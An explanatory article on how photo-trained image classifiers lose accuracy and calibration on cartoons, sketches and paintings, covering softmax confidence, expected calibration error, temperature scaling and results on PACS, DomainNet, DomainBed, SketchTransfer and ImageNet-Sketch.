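# Image classifiers trained on photographs and tested on cartoons and sketches: accuracy and confidence

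## What changes between a photograph and a drawing, and how accuracy and confidence are measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog, horse or elephant. Most classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures, and the standard collections consist mainly of photographs. A network trained this way can be very accurate on new photographs and still make many errors on cartoons, sketches and paintings of the same animals, which people usually recognise easily. The network also gives a probability that each answer is right. On drawings, that probability often falls by less than the accuracy does, so anyone who relies on it will trust the network too much.

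### What a drawing keeps

A colour photograph of a dog on a lawn shows the dog's outline, its parts (ears, muzzle, legs, tail) and their proportions, along with its fur, the colour of its coat, the shadow under its belly and the grass. A careful line drawing keeps the outline, parts and proportions and drops nearly everything else. For one set of test pictures, Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023), in *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, asked an artist to draw 48 objects from photographs at two levels of detail. Half of the objects were natural things such as animals and plants. The detailed black-and-white drawings kept most of the contours but lost the colour and some of the texture. In the looser sketches, the artist also distorted contours and the size of some parts, and left hardly any texture.

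People understand line drawings well. A probable reason, according to *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment*, is that line drawings preserve how contours curve and where they cross, such as the arch of a back or the corner where a foreleg meets the chest. But even a picture that preserves the coarse edges of a scene carries different information from a photograph, especially about shading, according to *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception* (2021), so a drawing is not simply a photograph reduced to its edges. Shading in a photograph shows that a dog's ribcage is round, whereas someone looking at a bare outline has to supply the roundness.

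The labelling guide in *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) describes cartoons as simplified drawings with bright colours, exaggerated features and often outlines. A cartoon dog therefore tends to have colour, though perhaps not a real dog's colour, and its head may be as big as its body. *Learning to Incorporate Texture Saliency Adaptive Attention to Image Cartoonization* (Gao, Zhang and Tian, 2022) describes how cartoons and photographs differ at the level of pixels. In a cartoon, abrupt changes of brightness are concentrated at the edges, and the areas beside the edges vary smoothly. In a photograph, abrupt and gradual changes are mixed together. Photographed fur, for example, has fine light and dark strands over a slowly varying brown, which a cartoonist replaces with a flat patch of brown and a dark outline.

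Free-hand sketches are the least uniform. In their survey *Deep Learning for Free-Hand Sketch*, Xu, Hospedales and colleagues (2020) stress that sketches are sparse and abstract and vary a great deal with the person drawing. People asked to draw a cat may show the whole animal or leave out the body, exaggerate it as a caricaturist would, or reduce it to something close to a symbol. Sketches usually have no background, which helps a classifier by removing clutter that could mislead it. Xu and colleagues exclude cartoons, professional pencil drawings and computed edge maps from what they call a sketch, but other researchers use the word more loosely, so an accuracy figure for "sketches" is hard to interpret without knowing where the sketches came from.

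Pictures are hard to place on a single scale from photograph to drawing. A cartoon dog may keep some colour but lose its true proportions, while a careful line drawing keeps the proportions but loses the colour. *Learning from Synthetic Animals* (2019) gives the example of a painted tiger, which still has its yellow and black stripes. Sketches and clip art look less like real animals. The general word for a non-photographic depiction is *rendition*, which covers cartoons, sketches, paintings, sculptures and toys.

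### From a picture to a probability

A network receives a picture as numbers. *From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) compares photographs with drawings using VGG-16, a 16-layer network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each picture is 150,528 numbers. The early layers pass small grids of weights over the picture and compute how strongly each patch matches each grid. One grid may respond to a vertical edge and another to a fine hairy pattern. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas, and the last layer produces a raw score for each class, called the *logit*. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled pictures so that the right class gets a higher probability.

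In photographs of dogs, fur and a dog's outline nearly always appear together, so a network could classify most of its training pictures correctly by relying on either. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls a dataset "diagonal" when several such cues always vary together, so that the labels don't show which cue matters. The cues in photographs are less strongly correlated than that, but a network can still develop a *texture bias*, a tendency to go by surface pattern when pattern and outline disagree. The opposite tendency is a *shape bias*. Line drawings remove the surface pattern that a texture-biased network relies on.

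To turn logits into probabilities, networks use the softmax function. If there are *K* classes and class *k* has the logit *z*ₖ, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a picture gets logits of 4 for dog, 2 for horse and 1 for elephant. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probability of dog is 54.6/64.7, or 0.84. The network's prediction is the class with the highest probability, here dog, and its *confidence* is that probability.

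Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a cartoon of the same dog lacks much of what the network responds to, so that all three logits drop by 3, to 1, −1 and −2. The dog's probability is still 0.84 because the gaps between the logits have not changed. Confidence falls only when the leading logit drops relative to the others. Softmax also reserves no probability for "none of these". A network whose only classes are dog, horse and elephant will divide all its probability among those three when given a fox, and its confidence can never fall below 1/*K*.

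### Domains and shifts

A *domain* is a set of images that share a source or style, such as photographs, cartoons or sketches. The *source domain* is the one a classifier trains on, the *target domain* is the different one on which researchers test it, and the difference between them is the *domain shift*. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, give the usual definition of one particular kind, *covariate shift*, by two conditions. Write *X* for the image, *Y* for its label, and *s* and *t* for source and target:

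$$P_s(X) \neq P_t(X) \quad\text{and}\quad P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X)$$

Moving from photographs to cartoons changes the images, but the correct label for any given image is assumed to stay the same. This assumption is usually fair, since a clear cartoon of a dog is labelled a dog in any collection, but it can fail for crude sketches. A drawing with four legs and a tail might be a dog or a horse, and if one collection labels it by what the artist meant and another by what most viewers answer, the labels will disagree. Even when the assumption holds, it is of limited help because hardly any image could have come from both domains. Cartoons then have correct labels of the same kind as photographs, but a network trained on photographs has no cartoons from which to learn them.

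How unfamiliar cartoons are to a network depends on the images it was trained on. Some networks train only on photographs, while others train on several styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, before being tested on cartoons. Researchers call both setups *domain generalisation* as long as training uses no images from the target domain. If training also uses target images, usually without labels, the task is called *domain adaptation* and is easier. Networks trained on huge quantities of pictures from the web need separate treatment, because those pictures already include drawings. A good score on cartoons shows that such a network can classify them, but doesn't show whether it has generalised to anything new.

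*Domain contamination* is the presence of target-style images in data that researchers assume contains none. Mucsányi and colleagues note that starting from a pretrained network brings in its entire pretraining dataset. They add that information also leaks when researchers choose a network's settings based on its results on the target domain, even if they never train on target images.

### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

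*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images whose highest-scored class is the correct one. Researchers sometimes have to decide which classes count as correct. ImageNet, the standard training collection, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, several of which are breeds of dog. When Singer and colleagues tested a network on a drawing labelled "dog", they accepted any of the breeds as correct. They say this rule may slightly overestimate performance, but they applied it to photographs and drawings alike. Accuracies from tests with different lists of classes are not directly comparable, because blind guessing gets a third of the pictures right with three equally common classes and one in a thousand with a thousand.

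Confidence is useful to the extent that it matches accuracy, and the name for the match is *calibration*. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. As a formula, with Ŷ for the predicted class and P̂ for its confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

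A network is *overconfident* if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and *underconfident* if it is lower. These definitions concern only the predicted class. A stricter version also covers the probabilities the network gives to the other classes. For example, among pictures that the network gives a 30% probability of being a horse, 30% should be horses.

Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. A network that gets half of all cartoons right and assigns a confidence of 0.5 to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. A fall in accuracy on cartoons does not by itself imply overconfidence. Dong and colleagues prove that covariate shift need not upset calibration. Calibration carries over when, at each level of confidence, the network is right as often in the target domain as in the source domain. Its accuracy could then fall on harder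 pictures, and its confidence would fall to match.

To measure how far a network is from calibration, researchers sort its predictions into *M* groups, or bins, by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

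Here *n* is the number of predictions, |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and cautioned that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Telling them apart requires looking at the individual bins, usually in a *reliability diagram*, which plots accuracy against confidence.

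In an invented example, a classifier has an accuracy of 90% and a mean confidence of 92% on photographs. It then classifies 100 cartoons, and its predictions fall into two bins.

| Cartoons in bin | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Accuracy on the 100 cartoons is 50%. Mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79, and ECE is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.29. Between photographs and cartoons, accuracy drops by 40 percentage points and confidence by only 13. The lower confidence gives users some warning, but far too little, since 24 of the 60 high-confidence answers are wrong. ECE here equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy because both bins are overconfident. If one bin were underconfident, the two errors would partly cancel in the averages, and ECE would be larger than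 that difference.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for a badly calibrated network is *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one positive number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. The new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 nothing changes, and the dog with logits 4, 2 and 1 keeps its probability of 0.84. At *T* = 2 the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the dog's probability falls to 0.63. As *T* grows, confidence approaches 1/*K*, and as *T* shrinks towards zero, it approaches 1. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

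To choose *T*, Guo and colleagues minimise the *negative log-likelihood* on labelled images held back from training. This is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and it penalises confident errors heavily. In the example with three animals, the penalty at *T* = 1 is 0.17 if the picture shows a dog and 2.17 if it shows a horse. At *T* = 2 the penalties are 0.46 and 1.46. If every picture with these logits shows either a dog or a horse, *T* = 1 gives the lower average penalty when more than about 71% show dogs, and *T* = 2 gives the lower one when fewer do. The negative log-likelihood is also the usual training loss, which helps to explain overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can lower the loss further just by raising confidence.

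Temperature scaling assumes that the held-back images and the later test images come from the same distribution, which isn't true when the test images are cartoons. The invented classifier's confidence on photographs exceeds its accuracy by two points, so the best temperature for photographs would probably be only slightly above 1. Using that temperature on the cartoons would leave most of the 29-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

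### What different kinds of evidence can answer

The most direct evidence comes from drawings that people made and researchers collected. Some studies train a network on several styles and test it on one left out of training, to measure how well what it learned carries over to a new style. Others test photo-trained ImageNet networks on collected renditions, to measure how much accuracy falls when the style is unlike most of the training data. Neither design can isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy, because cartoon dogs and photographed dogs differ in breed, pose and background as well as style.

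Using a computer to turn a photograph of a dog into a cartoon or drawing keeps the dog and its pose the same. This can show which change in appearance lowers accuracy, though a program's cartoon may not resemble an artist's. A poor score might also mean that a drawing is too crude for anyone to name, so researchers show the same drawings to people. If a network does well, they can test whether drawings in its training data are the reason, most clearly by adding or removing drawings and training again. They often measure *effective robustness*, the accuracy under shift beyond what a network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicts.

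Measuring calibration on renditions shows whether confidence falls far enough to indicate the extra errors. This requires the network's probabilities as well as its predicted classes. Someone with only unlabelled cartoons can compute neither accuracy nor ECE, so they need theory to establish what assumptions would let them predict the errors or correct the confidence without labels.

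## Classifiers trained on some picture styles and tested on another

PACS is a collection of 9,991 pictures in four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches) and seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, horse, guitar, house and person). Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because researchers were studying domain generalisation mainly on photographs. The four domains of VLCS, a popular collection at the time, are all sets of photographs that differ in how people gathered and composed them. Networks already handled those differences fairly well, and anyone short of one sort of photograph can usually collect more. Sketches and particular styles of art are scarcer, so a classifier that learned from other kinds of picture is more useful there.

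Li and colleagues chose classes that several existing collections shared. The photographs come from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, the hand-drawn sketches from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, and the cartoons and paintings from Google Images. The cartoons and photographs differ in more than style, because the cartoons are not versions of the photographs.

### Leaving one style out

The usual test on PACS leaves one domain out of training. To measure accuracy on cartoons, Li and colleagues pooled the photographs, paintings and sketches, trained on nine tenths of them, kept the remaining tenth for validation (checking the network during training), and then classified every cartoon. They did the same for each of the other domains. Their baseline was AlexNet, a 2012 network already trained to classify ImageNet, which they trained further on the pooled pictures without using information about each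 picture's style. When each style was left out of training, the network correctly classified 87.7% of the photographs, 63.3% of the paintings, 63.1% of the cartoons and 54.1% of the sketches. Random guessing among seven equally common classes would get 14% right.

Some drawings are hard for any network, so Li and colleagues also measured accuracy when a network trained on the same domain as the test pictures. On average, accuracy was 20.2 points lower when the test domain was missing from training. On VLCS, where every domain is photographic, the drop was 10.0 points. Accuracy therefore fell about twice as much with a change of style as with a change of photo collection, although the two benchmarks also have different classes.

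None of these networks was trained only on photographs. The one tested on cartoons was also trained on paintings and sketches, and all of them started from ImageNet weights, so even the one tested on photographs had already been trained on photographs. In the same study, a small classifier on top of fixed ImageNet features got 89.9% on photographs, slightly more than the fully retrained AlexNet, but only 50.3% on sketches. ImageNet training therefore accounts for much of the 87.7% on held-out photographs. The networks that got 87.7% on photographs and 54.1% on sketches were trained on different pictures, so the difference between those figures doesn't measure how much accuracy a photo-trained network would lose on sketches.

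Better networks and training have narrowed the gap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the test in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) using ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that also started from ImageNet weights. They randomly cropped and recoloured the training pictures and turned a tenth of them grey. Accuracy rose to 97.8% on held-out photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 77.9% on cartoons and 79.1% on sketches. Paintings and sketches gained about 25 points each and cartoons about 15, which left cartoons as the hardest domain by a small margin. Both studies give accuracy by domain rather than by class, so they don't show whether accuracy falls more for giraffes than for guitars, and neither reports calibration.

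### Training on photographs alone

A network whose only PACS training pictures are photographs does much worse on drawings. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) reports that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had an accuracy of 64.1% on paintings, 29.1% on sketches and 23.6% on cartoons after plain training on photographs.

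Those figures come from earlier publications and may be too low. When Efthymiadis and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older and generally weaker network, on the same photographs, its accuracy was 37.3% on cartoons and 38.8% on sketches. Published results for AlexNet are higher, at 42.7% and 42.0%. Accuracy on cartoons after plain training on PACS photographs can thus range from 24% to 43%, depending on the network and the details of training.

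All these figures are well below the 63.1% that AlexNet reached on cartoons after training on photographs, paintings and sketches. Part of that advantage may come from the number of training pictures. PACS has only 1,670 photographs, and the paintings and sketches add thousands of pictures as well as two new styles.

| Network and training | Source | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
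| AlexNet, three other domains, plain | Li and colleagues | 63.3% | 63.1% | 54.1% |
| AlexNet, photographs only, plain | Efthymiadis and colleagues | 54.3% | 37.3% | 38.8% |
| AlexNet, photographs only, with edge maps and effects | Efthymiadis and colleagues | 63.6% | 50.8% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-50, three other domains, plain | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 88.1% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| ResNet-18, photographs only, plain | Efthymiadis and colleagues | 64.1% | 23.6% | 29.1% |
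| ResNet-18, photographs only, with edge maps and effects | Efthymiadis and colleagues | 68.0% | 54.5% | 74.1% |

The rows with edge maps show how much a network can improve without training on a single human drawing. Efthymiadis and colleagues use a program that finds the edges in each photograph, thins them to lines and deletes small fragments. For a photograph of a dog, this leaves something like an outline, with most of the fur gone. The network trains on the photograph and the edge map under the same label, and training minimises

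$$\ell_I + \lambda\,\ell_S$$

where ℓ_I is the loss on the photograph, ℓ_S is the loss on its edge map, and λ sets how much the edge map counts. The program also alters the photographs with effects from a library of 76, such as blur, changes of contrast and simulated weather. At test time, the network classifies both the drawing and the drawing's own edge map. If a class has probability *p*_I from the drawing and *p*_S from the edge map, its combined score is

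$$p_I^{\,0.75}\,p_S^{\,0.25}$$

Most of the benefit of edge maps comes from using them in training. Adding them to AlexNet's training pictures raised its accuracy on sketches from 38.8% to 67.0% and on cartoons from 37.3% to 48.2%, even when it classified only the original drawing at test time. The photographs already contained these outlines, but AlexNet had made little use of them when trained without edge maps. Accuracy may have risen less on cartoons because an edge map keeps a real animal's proportions, which a cartoonist changes.

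It is debatable how far this counts as learning from photographs alone, because an edge map is already close to a line drawing and the library of effects includes groups named "artistic" and "edges". With ResNet-18, the method scores 74.1% on sketches, ten points above the best earlier result that Efthymiadis and colleagues list, but an older method matched it on cartoons, at 54.3%, and scored higher on paintings, at 71.4%.

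Someone who has only photographs also has to choose between methods. Across the methods they compared, Efthymiadis and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between accuracy on held-back photographs and accuracy on the target domains. Someone choosing by accuracy on held-back photographs would therefore have passed over most of the methods that work, including theirs. Accuracy on altered photographs was a much better guide if the alterations differed from those used in training. Choosing a method this way raised accuracy on the PACS target domains by 22.2 points compared with choosing by accuracy on ordinary photographs.

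Researchers also publish results for networks that train on PACS cartoons alone and then classify the other three domains. ResNet-18 with plain training averages 70.0% on this test, against 38.9% when it trains on PACS photographs alone. Efthymiadis and colleagues consider the comparison invalid. A network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and then trained on cartoons has learned from two domains, and one of its three tests is on photographs.

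### More classes and more kinds of drawing

PACS has only seven classes and puts all its sketches in one domain. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a far larger set, DomainNet, with about 0.6 million pictures in 345 classes. One of its six domains, *real*, contains photographs. The others are *painting*, *clipart*, *sketch*, *infograph* (explanatory graphics that contain a particular object) and *quickdraw*.

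Peng and colleagues collected the pictures for every domain except quickdraw by entering a class name and a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting", into image search engines. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing unsuitable results, and kept a picture only if two of them agreed on it. They kept about 423,500 of 1.2 million pictures. The quickdraw pictures come from players of the online game *Quick, Draw!*, with 500 drawings per class.

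Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ResNet-50 on each DomainNet domain after plain training on the other five. Accuracy was 60.6% on real, 58.4% on clipart, 49.7% on sketch, 46.3% on painting, 19.2% on infograph and 12.8% on quickdraw. Random guessing among 345 equally common classes would get 0.3%. The network tested on quickdraw had trained on the sketch domain, so training on one kind of sketch helped little with another. The sketch domain came from web searches, which turn up many careful drawings, whereas quickdraw came from a guessing game in which most players draw only as much as they need to.

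Accuracy was only two points lower on clip art than on photographs here, but the two figures again came from networks trained on different pictures. Only the network tested on clip art had trained on DomainNet's photographs.

Efthymiadis and colleagues trained on photographs alone using Mini-DomainNet, a subset of DomainNet with 126 classes and four domains. With plain training, ResNet-18 was 50.5% accurate on clip art, 53.9% on paintings and 38.4% on sketches. Their method with edge maps and effects raised these to 55.6%, 59.0% and 57.5%, again with the largest gain on sketches.

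The 50.5% accuracy on clip art is more than twice the 23.6% that the same type of network reached on PACS cartoons, even though Mini-DomainNet has 18 times as many classes. Differences between clip art and cartoons may explain part of the gap. But Mini-DomainNet also has about 58,000 training photographs, compared with about 1,500 in PACS, and Efthymiadis and colleagues ran and tuned the Mini-DomainNet baseline themselves. The very low figure for PACS cartoons is probably due to a small training set and poor settings as well as the change of style.

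### Specialised algorithms against plain training

Plain training pools the pictures from all source domains and minimises the average loss. Researchers call it *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). For *n* pictures *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, and a network *f* with weights θ, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

Most specialised algorithms for domain generalisation also use the information about which domain each picture came from. One of them, CORAL, compares the domains by the features that the network computes before its last layer. If μ_d is the mean of the features in domain *d* and C_d is their covariance (how they vary together), a typical version of CORAL minimises

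$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \Bigl( \lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_{d'} \rVert^2 \Bigr)$$

Some algorithms match the mean and spread of the features from photographs and paintings. This is meant to make the last layer depend less on style, so that it also works on cartoons. Others give extra weight to the styles with the most errors, train on blends of pictures in different styles, or hold back one of the source styles during training to imitate an unfamiliar one.

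By 2020 there were dozens of these algorithms, most with reported gains. But researchers had used different networks and chosen settings in different ways, which some had not described. To compare algorithms under equal conditions, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote a program, DomainBed. Its first version covered ERM and eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets, including PACS and DomainNet. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

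When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using held-back pictures from the source domains, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, and CORAL, the best of the other algorithms, averaged 67.2%. On PACS alone, CORAL scored 86.0% and ERM 85.7%. Both differences are too small to take seriously given the uncertainty in the scores. A few algorithms did slightly better than ERM on PACS cartoons. The top two both scored 79.9%, compared with 77.9% for ERM, but they scored between four and seven points lower than ERM on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claimed only that substantial gains over ERM were hard to get on these datasets, not that no algorithm could beat it.

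The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using labelled cartoons instead of source pictures, the accuracy of plain training on cartoons rose from 77.9% to 82.8%. That gain is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the nine algorithms on cartoons, and it comes from the kind of leak that Mucsányi and colleagues warn about. A published gain of two or three points therefore means little unless readers know which pictures the researchers used to choose the settings.

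Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also asked why anyone should expect a network trained only on photorealistic pictures to classify cartoons, and pointed out that the easiest solution in practice would be to label a small set of cartoons. Every algorithm assumes that something stays the same from one domain to the next, and nobody can test that assumption without pictures from the new domain.

The main DomainBed finding has held up fairly well. *ERM++* (2023) reports that tuning plain training (ERM) further, including how long it runs, was enough to beat both the earlier ERM baselines and all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls the DomainBed result pivotal and credits it with moving the field towards stricter evaluation.

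*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes the success of plain pooled training as still unexplained, and proves that pooling is not the best strategy when the correct label for a given image differs between domains. Such differences violate the covariate shift assumption, so they are more likely to matter for crude sketches than for clear cartoons.

Some newer algorithms reportedly beat ERM. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), a specialised algorithm does so on all of DomainBed's non-synthetic datasets. Both algorithms were tuned using labelled images from the test domain, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how well the new algorithm would do for someone without labelled cartoons. Combining many networks is a better-supported way to improve on ERM. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that averaging the predictions of several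 networks and averaging their weights to make a single network both outperform ERM. Each combination in its experiments uses 18 networks, so training takes far more computation.

Most of these comparisons use the same pretraining. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows the DomainBed protocol with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did in 2020. Changing the starting network can make a larger difference than changing the algorithm. Efthymiadis and colleagues tried ViT-Small, a transformer, which relates patches of a picture to one another instead of passing small grids over it. It was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, then on the usual 1,000. After further training on PACS photographs alone, it averaged 74.5% on the other three domains, compared with 65.9% for ResNet-18.

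It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the pretraining, because the architecture changed too, and a bigger pretraining collection may contain more drawings. Tuning still matters with transformers. In *ERM++*, carefully tuned plain training of ViT-B, a larger transformer, outperformed the ordinary ERM recipe by 15%. It also matched methods that use large text encoders and methods that keep adjusting the network with test pictures.

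### When unlabelled sketches are available

Someone who wants to classify sketches often has plenty of them but no labels. *SketchTransfer* (Lamb, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) is a test of domain adaptation for this situation. The labelled pictures are the photographs of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes. The sketches come from *Quick, Draw!*, whose players had 20 seconds for each drawing, and Lamb and colleagues reduced them to the same size. *Quick, Draw!* has no deer, which leaves nine classes, five of them animals (bird, cat, dog, frog and horse). There are 90,000 unlabelled sketches for training and 22,500 labelled ones for testing.

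A network trained in the ordinary way on the photographs classified 23.3% of the sketches correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Lamb and colleagues raised this to 38.7% without using any sketches. Most of the improvement came from *instance normalisation*, which rescales the features of each picture by that picture's own mean and spread, and so removes some of the effect of overall contrast. They also trained on blends of two photographs, with the labels blended to match, and penalised the network when tiny changes to a photograph altered its prediction.

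Unlabelled sketches helped only in some combinations. In *domain-adversarial training*, a second network learns to tell from the classifier's features whether a picture is a photograph or a sketch, while the classifier learns to produce features that make this impossible. Combined with instance normalisation, this reached 30.3%, less than the 35.8% from instance normalisation without sketches. Matching the features of two domains does not guarantee that sketched dogs end up near photographed dogs, because they could just as well end up near photographed horses.

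The best accuracy with unlabelled sketches was 58.9%. The network combined domain-adversarial training with several methods that encourage it to give similar sketches the same label, and a final stage adjusted it on sketches only. Lamb and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, and this result had a standard deviation of nearly three points. A network trained on labelled sketches got 87.3%. Using unlabelled sketches closed about two fifths of the gap between the best network trained only on photographs and the one trained on labelled sketches. The same combination of methods had almost matched labelled training when transferring between two collections of digits, so sketches seem to be much harder.

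In SketchTransfer, the network trained only on photographs was most accurate on sketches of planes, trucks and ships. Adding unlabelled sketches to the training greatly improved accuracy on birds, cats, dogs, frogs and horses. Animals may have been harder partly because Lamb and colleagues counted sketches of lions and tigers as cats, and flamingos and penguins as birds. The best network trained with unlabelled sketches still confused cats and horses with dogs. Many players drew only the face of a cat or dog, and often the only clear difference was that the cat had pointed ears and the dog round ones. A network trained on photographs, which contain many other cues, may rely little on the ears.

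## Photo-trained ImageNet classifiers tested on collected sketches and renditions

The networks in the PACS and DomainNet tests started from ImageNet weights and were then trained further on each benchmark's own pictures. A simpler test is to give an ImageNet network drawings of things it already has classes for, without further training. ImageNet suits this test because its annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." (quoted in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020). Some renditions got in anyway, including many in the triceratops class.

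### An early test on human sketches

Ballester and Araujo (2016), in *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, expected ImageNet networks to recognise most sketches about as well as people do. They tested AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, on free-hand sketches from TU-Berlin, which also supplied some of the PACS sketches. They used 80 sketches in each of nine categories: bird, cat, dog, frog, horse, airplane, car, ship and truck. ImageNet's classes are narrower, so the researchers accepted any of 118 labels as correct for a dog and any of 60 for a bird.

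In eight of the nine categories, neither network ranked a correct label first for any sketch. The only correct first-place labels were for a few bird sketches. AlexNet ranked a dog label no higher than ninth for any dog sketch, and the horse label no higher than 453rd out of 1,000 for any horse sketch.

The wrong answers were nearly the same whatever the sketch showed. "Safety pin" was among AlexNet's ten most probable labels for 74 of the 80 horses and 73 of the 80 birds. "Hook" was among GoogLeNet's top ten for every bird and every cat, and for all but one of the dogs. "Stethoscope" and "nematode" (a thin worm) were also frequent. Ballester and Araujo suggest that these things consist of thin, simple lines, so a drawing made of a few lines resembles them.

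They also recorded the position of the correct label for each sketch. Birds and dogs had the best positions, and the researchers suggested that this was partly because ImageNet has more photographs of them. Having more acceptable labels may also have helped. The published positions only make sense as those of the highest-placed acceptable label, and with 118 dog labels, one of them will be near the top of any list. If *k* labels are placed at random among 1,000, the highest is on average at position 1001/(*k* + 1), which is the value in the last column of this table.

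| Sketches | Acceptable labels | AlexNet, mean position | GoogLeNet, mean position | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 60 | 27 | 42 | 16 |
| Dog | 118 | 83 | 188 | 8 |
| Cat | 5 | 387 | 276 | 167 |
| Frog | 3 | 711 | 603 | 250 |
| Horse | 1 | 724 | 780 | 500 |

Ballester and Araujo judged the networks better than random guessing on average, but once the number of labels is taken into account, both networks ranked all five animals lower than a random order would have. A network that gives its highest scores to thin objects for almost any line drawing will rank every animal lower.

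The bird sketches that AlexNet ranked best had slightly more realistic proportions, more detail in the feathers and some texture. Ballester and Araujo judged this by eye and found even the worst-ranked birds easy to recognise.

### ImageNet-Sketch

TU-Berlin has 250 categories, many of which don't match ImageNet's. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced a dataset of sketches for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" and the class name, restricted the search to black-and-white pictures and took 100 results. They then deleted by hand any pictures that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If a class had fewer than 50 pictures left, they added flipped and rotated copies.

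Wang and colleagues' paper gives the total as 50,000 images, but *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives 50,889, or about 50 per class. The larger number better fits the original results, in which AlexNet classified 6,123 images correctly, an accuracy of 12.0%.

An accuracy of 12.0% is low, but far above chance. It is also much higher than AlexNet's accuracy on TU-Berlin, where the model failed almost completely. The difference is probably because these sketches, like those in DomainNet's sketch domain, came from web searches and are more carefully drawn than the ones TU-Berlin collected from ordinary contributors.

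AlexNet made some confident errors on the new set. It classified an Afghan hound as a mop with a confidence of 0.74, probably because the drawn fur looked like a mop head. It also classified a tricycle as a safety pin, with a confidence of 0.51. Wang and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate reliance on local patterns, so the examples don't show how common confident errors are.

To reduce that reliance, they trained AlexNet further on ImageNet photographs with a penalty. A small extra classifier tries to name the object from each local patch, and the main network learns to classify the whole picture while making the patches uninformative. With *P* patches, the main network minimises

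$$\ell_{\text{image}} - \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\ell_{\text{patch},\,i}$$

where ℓ_image is the usual loss, the other terms are the losses of the patch classifier, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on sketches rose from 12.0% to 13.1%. The new network got 1,617 sketches right that the old one had got wrong, including the Afghan hound, and got 1,098 wrong that the old one had got right. Domain-adversarial training, which also uses unlabelled sketches, reached only 13.6%.

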